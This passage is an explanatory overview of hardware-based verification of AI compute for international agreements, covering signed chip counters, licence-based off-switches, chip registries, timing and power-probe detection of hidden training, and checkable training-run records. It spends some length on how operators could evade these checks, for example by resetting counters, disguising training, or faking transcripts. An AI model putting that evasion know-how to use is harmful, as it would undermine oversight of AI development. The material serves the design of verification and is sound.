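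| C | 3,000 | 3,415 (day 12) | It broke, and D replaced it | 415 |
| D | 2 (day 12) | 624 | It replaced C | 622 |
| E | 6,100 | None | It did not answer | Up to 2,592 |

A working monotonic counter never falls, so chip B is faulty or someone has tampered with it. The verifier can no longer tell how much work B did and has to assume it ran at peak speed for all 30 days. With daily readings, the verifier could use the 29 good days and assume peak speed only for the day of the reset. That would give a total of at most 1,089, which is 5% above the true figure.

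Daily readings would also catch a reset that monthly readings miss. If a new chip's counter starts the month at zero and the operator resets it after ten days, it will end the month at 691. Subtracting the monthly readings then gives 691 instead of 1,037, with no sign of the reset.

Chips C and D together did the normal amount of work. The verifier subtracts D's first reading because the manufacturer's tests had already used D a little. If C had broken before giving a final reading, the verifier would have had to assume that C ran at peak speed from its previous report until its removal. The verifier also needs evidence that C is broken, since an operator could declare a working chip dead and move it to another building.

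Chip E's missing report may just be late. Its counter keeps a running total, so if E reports on day 35, the reading will include the missing month. Until then, the verifier has to assume the worst case for E's usage that month.

Even with these assumptions, the verifier can rule out a breach of the threshold when many reports are missing. On day 25 the 10,000 chips have performed 8.64 × 10^24 operations. If 1,000 of them fail to report, the upper limit is 9.94 × 10^24, and the verifier can still rule out a breach. If 1,100 fail to report, the limit rises to 10.07 × 10^24, and the verifier no longer can. An operator that wants to prove it is below the threshold therefore has a reason to keep its chips reporting.

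### Two ways to build the meter

The cheaper way is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. The chipmaker would have to stop users from resetting them and connect them securely to the signing module. Firmware can reach these counters, so a firmware flaw could still expose them. Ansari suggests using the counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate. For treaties, Ansari suggests stronger designs, such as a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure.

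Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that works only while it has a usage allowance. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks each control something simple but essential, such as part of an addition or a switch that routes data. Each block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not run.
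2. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, so Petrie estimates that a block needs roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once each block has defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. But even if a block needed four times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only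 about 2% of the chip's transistors. There is more uncertainty about whether such small circuits can resist these attacks than about their size.

Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker has no key to extract, but the block also has no private key for signing readings. The authoriser has to work out usage from the licences it issues. If it gives each of 10,000 chips an allowance worth 10^21 FLOP, the total cannot exceed 10^25 FLOP. The manufacturer first has to determine how much computation a unit of allowance covers, because each block counts only the operations that pass through it. An auditor would also need to check the chip's layout for paths that avoid the blocks.

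The authoriser's figure is only an upper limit on usage, because a chip that receives an allowance and sits idle looks the same as one that uses it all. A restart wipes out any unused allowance, which makes the figure too high, whereas resetting an ordinary counter makes its figure too low and so helps a dishonest operator hide usage.

The limit also applies to hidden chips of this design, since they need licences too. An operator could submit the hidden chips' nonces along with those of its declared chips, but each licence works only once and on only one block, so the total would still stay within the limit. The drawback is the amount of signing required. If 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each renew their licences daily, the authoriser has to sign 100 million licences a day, or about 1,160 per second.

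The authoriser's private key is the most valuable target because whoever steals it can issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. The parties also need good backups of the keys, since losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

Hardware that checks licences is already on the market. Customers of Intel On Demand buy licences to unlock processor features, and the processor authenticates a licence before changing its configuration, according to the Linux kernel documentation. However, commercial use is weak evidence of how well such checks would withstand a determined government, because a state might gain a military advantage by evading a compute limit, which is a stronger motive than getting a processor feature without paying.

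Ansari places on-chip metering in the third of four readiness levels, "requires R&D", and cites another assessment that found no functional prototypes. The best available timetable comes from Aarne, Fist and Withers, who wrote about on-chip governance for CNAS (2024). According to Ansari, they estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for full implementation, and that the technology would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If the firms started in January 2027, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. The estimate predates Petrie's design and doesn't distinguish between ways of building the meter. Adapting existing counters would presumably be quicker.

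### Finding the chips that do not report

Chips sold before then will have no secure meter, and some later ones may never report. A verifier can notice a missing chip only if it has a list of the chips that should be there. A chip registry would provide this list by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and tracking it from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The registry could also record each chip's current owner. Ansari rates registry systems as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023.

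Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips for one operator. 9,700 report, inspectors find 180 in storage, and the operator hands over 90 broken ones. The other 30 could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^22 operations in a month, less than 1% of the 10^25 threshold, so the verifier might tolerate their absence for a while. But the threshold applies to a whole training run, which can last longer than a month. At 40% utilisation, about 800 chips missing from the registry, equal to 8% of the number listed, could reach the threshold in a year.

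A new chip registry would probably have gaps at first. Its operators would have to find the chips already in use, and they would have no record of chips from factories outside the scheme. To detect those unrecorded chips, a verifier would need other evidence, such as a data centre using far more electricity than its reporting chips would need.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another form of compute accounting that starts from the chips' total capacity. The operator shows what its chips were doing, partly by rerunning some of the work, and the verifier checks whether the remaining capacity is enough for a forbidden training run. Without signed counters, the result depends heavily on the assumed capacity. At peak speed, 10,000 chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If they run at 40% of that speed, an honest operator can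 account for only 1.04 × 10^25, which leaves 1.56 × 10^25 unexplained. Signed counters would let the verifier compare the operator's account with the work the chips did.

Some differences between declared and counted compute would still be hard to interpret. The counters would include calculations repeated to save memory, so a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP may appear as 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP could come from this repetition or from another model.

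### Working out which chips trained a model together

Even a complete and accurate total doesn't show how many models the chips trained. If a company's counters add up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP over three months, the company might have trained one model well above the EU threshold or six models at 5 × 10^24 each. To tell the difference, the verifier needs to know which chips worked together.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss verified cluster configuration as a partial answer. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so a reliable record of those connections shows which chips could have worked on the same model. Chips could also enforce a limit on their connections:

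- In a fixed set, the design that Kulp and colleagues proposed, chips have fast connections only within their own group, or pod.
- Under an adjustable cap, chips check one another's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and each will connect to only a certain number of others. A regulator can authorise a higher cap.

A small pod would make a large training run impractically slow. For example, 256 chips at 40% utilisation would take about 3.1 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. However, a fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain because chips in large clusters fail regularly and technicians need an authorised way to replace them.

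Reliable information about a whole cluster is also hard to get. Management software collects it, but the operator controls that software. A server's main processor can detect only its own connections, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the traffic that leaves an AI chip. Chips without the right keys couldn't work together, so whoever issued the keys could control the size of the cluster. An operator might still try to send data through the server's main processor instead of the direct links between chips, though this would be slower.

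Training across several sites weakens this approach considerably. Developers can give each site its own copy of the model and part of the training data, then combine the resulting updates periodically. An operator could tamper with just a few chips in each pod and use them to carry these updates between pods that are supposed to be separate, which is much less work than tampering with every chip.

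Newer training methods need so little communication that tampering may not be necessary. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained at sites on different continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 20 gigabytes, which averages about 9 megabytes per second over that interval. One proposal would restrict chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside their pod, more than 100 times what this model needed. A model 100 times larger would need about 0.9 gigabytes per second on the same schedule, still within the limit. These methods may not work as well for the largest models, but if they do, a bandwidth limit is a weak safeguard.

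The counters work wherever the chips are. But if an operator splits its 10,000 chips equally among four countries, each national verifier will find about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP after 30 days, and only the combined total will exceed the 10^25 threshold. The verifiers would have to share their readings, which some companies and governments will resist. They would also need evidence that the four sites worked on the same model. For this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sending a verifiable record of the computation behind each intermediate result along with the data.

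## Measuring GPU use without trusted counters

Without a secure meter, a verifier can still learn something about a GPU's use from how the hardware behaves. A busy GPU takes longer to complete a test task, and the current it draws depends on the kind of work it is doing.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explored the timing approach in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026). They assume that the operator may have modified both the server and the GPU's firmware, so the verifier can't rely on anything the GPU reports about itself. The verifier sends a task containing a nonce, checks the answer and times it. Unlike in a location check, the delay shows how long the GPU needed for the work. If an idle GPU of that type normally takes 10 seconds and this one takes 15, something else is probably running on it. Monfared and colleagues built four such tests, each putting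 a different load on the GPU.

### Hash puzzles

The hash puzzle works like bitcoin mining. The verifier sends a random number $s$ and a target, and the GPU has to find an $x$ that satisfies

$$H(s \,\|\, x) < \text{target}$$

There is no known shortcut, so the GPU tries one value of $x$ after another on thousands of parallel threads. The verifier can check the solution with a single hash. Each thread needs about 1 MB of memory, so the puzzle competes with other programs for memory as well as processing power.

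The solving time depends partly on luck. If the GPU makes $R$ attempts per second and each succeeds with probability $p$, the solving times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1/(Rp)$ seconds. A single puzzle is weak evidence that the GPU is idle. If an idle GPU takes one second on average and the verifier accepts failing it 5% of the time, the verifier must allow three seconds for one puzzle, and a GPU running at half speed would pass 78% of the time. With 20 puzzles, roughly the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, the verifier can allow 28 seconds in total, and the half-speed GPU would pass about 7% of the time.

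They timed 300 solutions of the puzzle on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, under each of three conditions: with nothing else running, with a language model using 2 GB of the GPU's memory, and with a larger model using 9 GB. The smaller model slowed the solutions moderately, and the larger one slowed them more.

### Squaring chains and matrix products

A delay function takes much of the luck out of the timing. The GPU squares a number, divides by a fixed number $N$, keeps the remainder and repeats. Starting from 2 with $N$ = 77, it gets 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a chain. The verifier can check a short proof instead of repeating all the steps. (The real $N$ is a product of two enormous primes, which the operator must not know because they would give it a shortcut.)

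The T4 ran 256 of these chains side by side, and Monfared and colleagues timed 100 runs at each chain length. The times varied far less than those of the hash puzzle. With chains of about a million squarings, running a language model on the same GPU also clearly changed the times.

Squaring chains use the GPU's general-purpose cores, but over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication on the tensor cores. The matrix test uses those cores. An H100 multiplies two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with 32,768 rows and columns, which takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. As in the hash puzzle, the GPU repeats this with new matrices until a hash of the product falls below a target.

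The verifier doesn't have to redo the multiplication to check a claimed product $C$. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, $r$, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

A wrong product has a probability of at most 1/2 of passing one round and at most 1/32 of passing five. Five rounds take about 3 × 10^10 operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the original work. GPUs round their results, so the verifier has to accept small differences between the two sides. When the H100 also ran language models, larger models delayed the answers more.

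### Filling the memory

The fourth test checks whether the operator has kept a large part of the GPU's memory free:

1. The verifier has the operator load random data, which can't be compressed, into the GPU's memory. In the experiments this was 60 GB on an H100, which has 80 GB.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, the verifier sends fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU computes hashes that require it to read the stored data in an unpredictable order.
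4. The verifier checks the combined hash and the response time.

To make room for a model, an operator can move the data to the server's main memory, but the GPU then has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, this added more than 350 milliseconds, far more than the roughly 10 milliseconds a signal might need to cross a region. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model, it didn't fit beside the 60 GB, so some of the data spilled into main memory and the answers slowed visibly.

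Smaller models can fit in the remaining 20 GB without displacing any data. An operator could also split a large model across many GPUs. A thousand supposedly idle H100s would have 20,000 GB free. Training commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, so that is enough for a model with about a trillion parameters. The verifier could prevent most of this hidden use by filling nearly all the memory, since an honest operator would have little use for that memory while the GPU was idle.

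### Overhead and untested attacks

Monfared and colleagues also ran each test for ten minutes alongside a working language model. The hash, squaring and matrix tests ran continuously, noticeably raised power use and took memory away from the model. The hash and squaring tests also clearly slowed the model. The memory test ran only occasionally, so it hardly affected power or speed. But it occupied most of the GPU's memory the whole time, so it is impractical on a GPU doing declared work with a large model.

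None of the experiments included an uncooperative operator. The researchers controlled the GPUs and made no attempt to hide the language models. They could still tell where the data was when they ran the memory test remotely, and when they read the data in advance to speed up the answer. But someone trying to cheat would have many more options, such as pausing the hidden work whenever a challenge arrived. The competing models were answering prompts, so the experiments don't show how training would affect the delays.

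Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. They give formulas for setting a pass threshold but did not set one for their own data, so the tests have no measured rates of false alarms or missed workloads.

### Recognising training from built-in sensors

A slow answer shows that a GPU is busy, but a regulator also wants to know whether it is training a model. Researchers have tried to recognise training from readings such as power, memory use and utilisation. The governance literature often quotes an accuracy of 95%, which Ansari describes as the accuracy of identifying AI training from data that includes power and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) instead describes it as the accuracy of distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and warns that it may not apply to frontier models in commercial data centres.

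The original result is narrower than Ansari describes. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used seven GPU readings to identify which kind of neural network was running. The readings covered utilisation, memory, temperature and power, but not network traffic. Every job in the data was a neural network, so the 95% doesn't measure how well their software could tell AI from other work, such as a weather simulation.

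The jobs came from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, explain that researchers ran well-known networks themselves and labelled the recordings, so nobody was disguising anything. Their best accuracy was 93%, and the 95% that Weiss and colleagues later reported may also be somewhat too high. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings because many used several GPUs. Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the recordings, not the jobs, between training and testing, so their software may have been tested on recordings from jobs it had already seen.

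In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a much more demanding test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, inference (using a finished model) and work unrelated to AI, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

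In 421 of the runs, the researchers disguised the training using 20 families of tricks, such as slowing the GPU's clock, imitating mining, or mixing training with inference. To simulate a new trick, they left one family out of the classifier's examples and tested it on that family. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs. Its worst results, 43% to 87%, came from tricks designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's internal workings.

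False alarms would be a problem on a large cluster. The classifier misclassified about 3% of the 30-second non-training samples as training. If 10,000 GPUs were all doing permitted work, it would flag about 300 of them every 30 seconds, so a regulator would have to look for repeated alarms.

As with Fleet Intelligence, the operator could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold for an untrusted operator only if the chip signs the readings and protects them from tampering, and the verifier can attest the monitoring software. A signed compute counter needs much the same protection, so this method doesn't solve the problem for existing GPUs.

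### Measuring current with an outside probe

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on language models that weren't in its training data.

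Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the GPU updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the GPU's processors do less work. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined inference with small updates to a few added parameters. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

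Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe for the simpler task of checking whether the current matched the work the operator had declared. The verifier first records the GPU's current while it is idle or doing other declared work, then raises an alarm if the current later differs from this baseline. Building the baseline requires no examples of training workloads. On one H200, the method caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

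An operator could try to hide training by also training while the reference recordings are made. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 5% of the 340 calibration samples would exceed it. Adding 18 samples of training to the calibration set raised this level enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely, and the monitor's output didn't show that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to make sure that the operator wasn't training while they recorded. The experiments also used a small model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises weren't adapted to the detector.

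A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the rise and fall in power as thousands of GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Varying the amount of work in each cycle could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. All the power data was simulated, and other work with a regular cycle can look like training.

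### Checking a chip that claims to be idle

These methods would be most useful alongside a signed report. If a chip's signed counter hasn't moved all night but a probe on its power cable shows the pattern of training, the verifier has good reason to suspect the counter. A cheating operator would have to defeat both the counter and the probe. Idleness is also the easiest claim to check by timing, since the verifier can fill the chip's memory without interrupting anyone's work.

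Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time. At that rate, 10,000 idle GPUs would set off about 1,200 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate.

The verifier also can't tell from a timing test which GPU answered. An operator could train on the declared H100 while an identical spare solved the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues suggest using tiny differences in how GPUs round their arithmetic as a fingerprint, but this identifies the GPU model and not the individual chip, and they accept that an identical GPU could answer instead. A signature from the declared chip wouldn't prove that it did the computation either, because the spare could compute the answer and the declared chip could sign it.

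Challenging many chips at once would help. If the verifier gives each of 1,000 H100s a different 60 GB set of random data, a single spare GPU can hold only one of these sets. A thousand correct and prompt answers would show that about 1,000 GPUs had that much memory available. However, the verifier would have to distribute 60 terabytes of data, and the operator could still answer with GPUs it had never declared.

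A current probe is at least attached to a particular GPU. An inspector can record the GPU's serial number while fitting the probe and seal the connection, which ties the readings to that chip as long as the seal holds. The current itself doesn't identify the chip, so if the operator swapped the GPU without breaking the seal, the probe would record the replacement's current instead.

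## Training-run records that an inspector can check

A signed counter can show that a chip performed 10^21 operations last month, and a current probe can show that it was probably training a model. But some rules depend on the model or its training data. An agreement might forbid training on certain biological data or require a safety test for every model above a certain size. To check compliance, an inspector needs a record of the training run and a way to verify it.

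*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which the chip stores a little evidence about each training run, the developer keeps the full record, and an inspector compares the two.

### Snapshots and transcripts

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. Each step uses some of the training data, so the weights at any moment depend on all the data and settings up to that point. Shavit's scheme makes use of this:

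1. From time to time, the chip's firmware takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, hashes it and logs the hash.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data, code and settings for the run, plus full copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the transcript of the run it came from. The inspector re-runs a few segments to see whether the declared data and code really lead from one checkpoint to the next.
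5. The inspector checks whether the training in the transcript was allowed.

The chip can keep a very long log because hashes are small. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, but its SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes. A chip that logged one hash an hour for five years would need about 1.4 megabytes. The developer needs far more storage, because re-running a segment requires both the weights and the training software's other stored values. Together these commonly take up 16 bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints of this model would take up 1.6 petabytes.

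The chip and the inspector each establish different things:

| What the inspector needs to know | How the inspector finds out |
|---|---|
| Which chip this is, and whether the approved logging firmware ran the whole time | The chip attests it |
| Which hashes the firmware logged, when, and whether the log is complete | The chip attests it |
| Whether a checkpoint matches what was in the chip's memory | The inspector hashes the checkpoint and compares |
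| Whether the declared data and code produced the checkpoint | The inspector re-runs part of the training |
| Whether the training obeyed the rules | The inspector examines the data, code and model |

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and each chip's hashes cover only its part of the model, so the transcript has to record how the developer divided it. This record also helps an inspector identify which chips worked on the same model, which operation counts don't show. If the logs of 5,000 chips all match parts of the same checkpoints, those chips trained the model together.

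Shavit proposes physical inspection as a backup to remote attestation. A false log signed with a stolen key would look genuine, but someone who examines the chip might find signs of tampering.

### How many chips to inspect

The inspector doesn't need to visit every chip. If a fraction $q$ of an operator's chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one of them is

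$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

For $q$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of chips hardly matters, since 300 checks are about as likely to find one of 100 chips that took part among 10,000 as one of 10,000 among a million. The share of chips that took part matters much more, because a 95% chance of detection takes roughly $3/q$ checks. If that share were only 0.1%, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks.

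An operator can leave evidence on a smaller share of its chips by using fewer of them for a secret training run, but the run then takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and wants to reach 10^25 FLOP in secret, which takes about 289,000 chip-days. If it used 10,000 chips, the run would take 29 days, but 10% of its chips would have evidence in their logs, and 30 checks would probably find one. If it used 1,000 chips, the run would take 289 days. An inspector who checked 100 chips a month would have a 95% chance of finding one of them after three months, with less than a third of the run complete.

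These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The inspector has a complete list of the chips. A hidden chip has no chance of selection, so more checks wouldn't help.
- The inspector chooses at random, and the operator can't swap the chosen chips or alter their logs beforehand.
- Every chip that took part has evidence of it. If the firmware takes snapshots so rarely that only half of the guilty chips logged one during the run, 300 checks have a 78% chance of success, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95%.
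- The inspector recognises the evidence. A hash on its own doesn't reveal whether the weights came from a forbidden run, so the operator has to explain every hash the inspector picks, and the inspector treats an unexplained one as a possible violation.

The last rule will cause some false alarms. If an honest developer has lost the records for one snapshot in 1,000, and the inspector picks one snapshot from each of 300 chips, there is a 26% chance that the developer can't explain at least one of them. An unexplained hash should therefore lead to further checks on that chip and its neighbours before anyone alleges a violation.

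### Re-running part of a run

A model with a single weight is enough to show what a re-run can establish. Suppose each training step moves the weight $w$ a fifth of the way towards the next data value $x$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.2\,(x - w)$$

If the weight starts at 2, the data values 5 and 4 take it to 2.6 and then 2.88. If the developer declares these two values but the chip logged the hash of 3.28, the transcript must be false. But the developer could solve the equation for $x$ and find that declaring 6 instead of 4 gives 3.28. The false transcript would then pass the check, even if the real weight came from different data.

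Inventing suitable data is much harder for a model with billions of weights, but it may still be possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, discusses ways to fake a transcript and possible defences. Much of this discussion comes from 2023 research by Choi and colleagues on proving what data a developer used.

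One defence is to require a random order for the training data, chosen in a way the inspector can verify. A developer then can't place an invented item exactly where it is needed to make the calculation work. The initial weights should also be verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose ones that lead to the desired result. The inspector can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the transcript lists just before it, because models tend to memorise their most recent training data.

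A random order doesn't work when the model generates its own training data during the run, because nobody can shuffle data that doesn't exist yet. This often happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generates such data, but this is less certain than controlling the order.

Another trick is to join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the only false one is where two runs join. If the inspector re-runs 20 segments at random, the chance of picking the false one is 2%. If 10% of the segments were false, the chance of picking at least one would be 88%. The inspector therefore also needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

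Re-running even 20 segments takes a lot of computing. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they make up 2% of the work, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take an inspector with 256 chips at 40% utilisation about 23 days.

The code can cheat as well. A program labelled as training could ignore the data's apparent content and copy in weights that the developer had hidden there. It would produce the declared checkpoint every time. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the usual structure of training:

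$$g_i = \nabla_W L\bigl(f_{W_i}(X_i)\bigr), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model with weights $W_i$, $X_i$ is a batch of data and $L$ measures the model's error. The gradient $g_i$ gives the direction in which to change the weights, and the update rule $u$ determines the size of the change. The inspector runs each function separately and can calculate the gradient with independent code. If the inspector also limits $u$ to a short program, the developer has few places left to hide a copying trick. The inspector would still need to review the developer's code for $f$ and $L$ carefully.

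Even a faithful re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU can add numbers in a different order each time, and different types of GPU may also calculate differently. The inspector therefore compares the checkpoint's hash with the chip's log, then measures how close the re-run's weights are to the checkpoint's. The re-run's hash can't be checked against the log because even a tiny difference in the weights changes the hash completely.

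Checking a record requires a tolerance wide enough for normal variation but too narrow for a false record to pass. In some of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. But the defences as a whole have had only limited testing, and Baker and colleagues warn that new attacks may be possible.

### Keeping the model and data secret

To re-run a segment, the inspector's computer needs the developer's weights, data and code, which may be worth billions of dollars. Shavit therefore uses a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have reason to trust.

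Baker and colleagues explain how this could work between rival states. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so that it can rely on the results. The inspected side controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. It watches the operators, searches them for storage devices on the way out and blocks radio signals, perhaps with a large metal enclosure, so that the inspectors leave with only the result.

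Limiting how much information inspectors can take away gives strong protection against copying the model. A set of 100 yes-or-no answers holds 100 bits, while the 200-gigabyte model in the earlier example has 1.6 trillion, so the answers can contain only a tiny part of it. They could still reveal something valuable, such as whether the developer used a particular training method, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions.

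The same cluster could check work other than training. For inference, the inspectors would regenerate a random sample of the model's answers. For a physics simulation, they would re-run the steps between two saved states, much as they do for training. Without these checks, an operator could label an undeclared training run as weather forecasting.

### Certificates signed during the run

The chip could instead record how it produced each result at the time, so that the inspector would have less to reconstruct. Baker and colleagues call such a record a workload certificate. It could attest that certain code and data produced a certain model, or that a certain model produced a certain output. In simplified form, a certificate for one training segment would be

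$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\bigl(sk,\; n \,\|\, H(\text{code}) \,\|\, H(\text{data}) \,\|\, H(W_{\text{start}}) \,\|\, H(W_{\text{end}})\bigr)$$

where $n$ is a nonce, $W_{\text{start}}$ the weights before the segment and $W_{\text{end}}$ the weights after it. The final weights of each segment should have the same hash as the starting weights of the next, so an inspector can follow the certificates from the random starting weights to the finished model. If the chips that later run the model also sign certificates, the inspector can check that they are using the model with that history.

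The developer must first declare which parts of memory hold the weights and which hold the data. The chip's system software (its firmware and operating system) checks the declaration while the program runs. For example, during training the chips repeatedly combine their gradients to update the weights, so if the program never updates a block of memory declared as weights in this way, something is wrong. The software can also sign a log of what it observed and leave the analysis to a trusted cluster.

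Checking certificates does not reveal work that has no certificate. The chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that an inspector can detect missing ones. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 409, three are missing. The certificates could also record how long the work took. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the certificates account for 6.8 million and the operator says the chips were busy the whole time, the other 400,000 need an explanation. At 40% utilisation, those hours are enough for about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

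An operator might also connect tampered chips to a cluster of unmodified ones and have the tampered chips pass instructions or data without logging them. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check that its neighbours are running the certificate software too. Encryption could then stop anyone from replacing a neighbour later.

Certificates reduce the need for re-runs but require much more trust in the chip. Shavit's chip has to log hashes accurately, while a chip that issues certificates also has to record which program used which data, even if the developer tries to disguise them. Doing this reliably is still an open research problem. If a flaw in the chip let the developer forge certificates, the inspector would have to re-run the work instead.

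### What a hash does not show

Both schemes rely on hashes, which identify a file without describing its contents. A developer might give an inspector the hash of a dataset called "public web text", and the chip might confirm that it trained on the file with that hash, but the file could still contain anything.

A person or program therefore has to inspect the data itself, and even then may not recognize what it contains. Suppose a rule forbids training on the genetic sequences of viruses. A developer could replace the four letters of DNA with four English words, so that the file contains only ordinary words. Counting the distinct words would reveal that there are just four, but a developer could instead encode the sequences in natural-looking sentences. A developer could also generate forbidden data inside the cluster, so that it never appears in the files loaded at the start.

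Baker and colleagues list several checks that could run on a trusted cluster:

- comparing the frequencies of words and other patterns with those in normal data
- tracing a random sample of the data to a public dataset or an outside supplier, or re-running the program that generated it
- testing how well an existing model predicts the data, since unusual material should be harder to predict
- using another AI model to look for suspicious content

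None of these is conclusive. Someone could have planted a hidden message in a public dataset, a supplier could be working with the developer, and legitimate new data may look unusual too.

The hash of a model can also leave out something important. A model's weights form large tables, and the same 12 numbers can make a table of three rows and four columns or one of four rows and three columns. If the software hashes only the numbers, both tables have the same hash, although they produce different results. Software also often rounds a model's weights to save memory when loading it, and a hash computed before this step doesn't cover the numbers the chip actually uses. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that mistakes like these could let two significantly different models share a hash even though the hash function is sound.

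### Monitoring inside a TEE

A monitoring program can examine a model or its inputs while they stay inside a TEE. The developer and the auditor first agree on the program. The TEE loads it and attests its hash. The developer's system releases the key to the encrypted weights only after checking this attestation. The program runs its tests and signs a verdict. The auditor never receives the weights, and it can hide its test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that auditors could carry out sophisticated evaluations of a model without direct access to its weights.

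Gloria Z, who wrote the post for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mainly interested in monitoring models in use. A regulator could require every request to pass through a safety filter and every server to log the models it runs and the computing power it uses. If the servers attest that they run software that does this, an auditor can confirm it without reading anyone's conversations. The software could send suspicious requests to another protected system for a decision, so no person would need to read those either.

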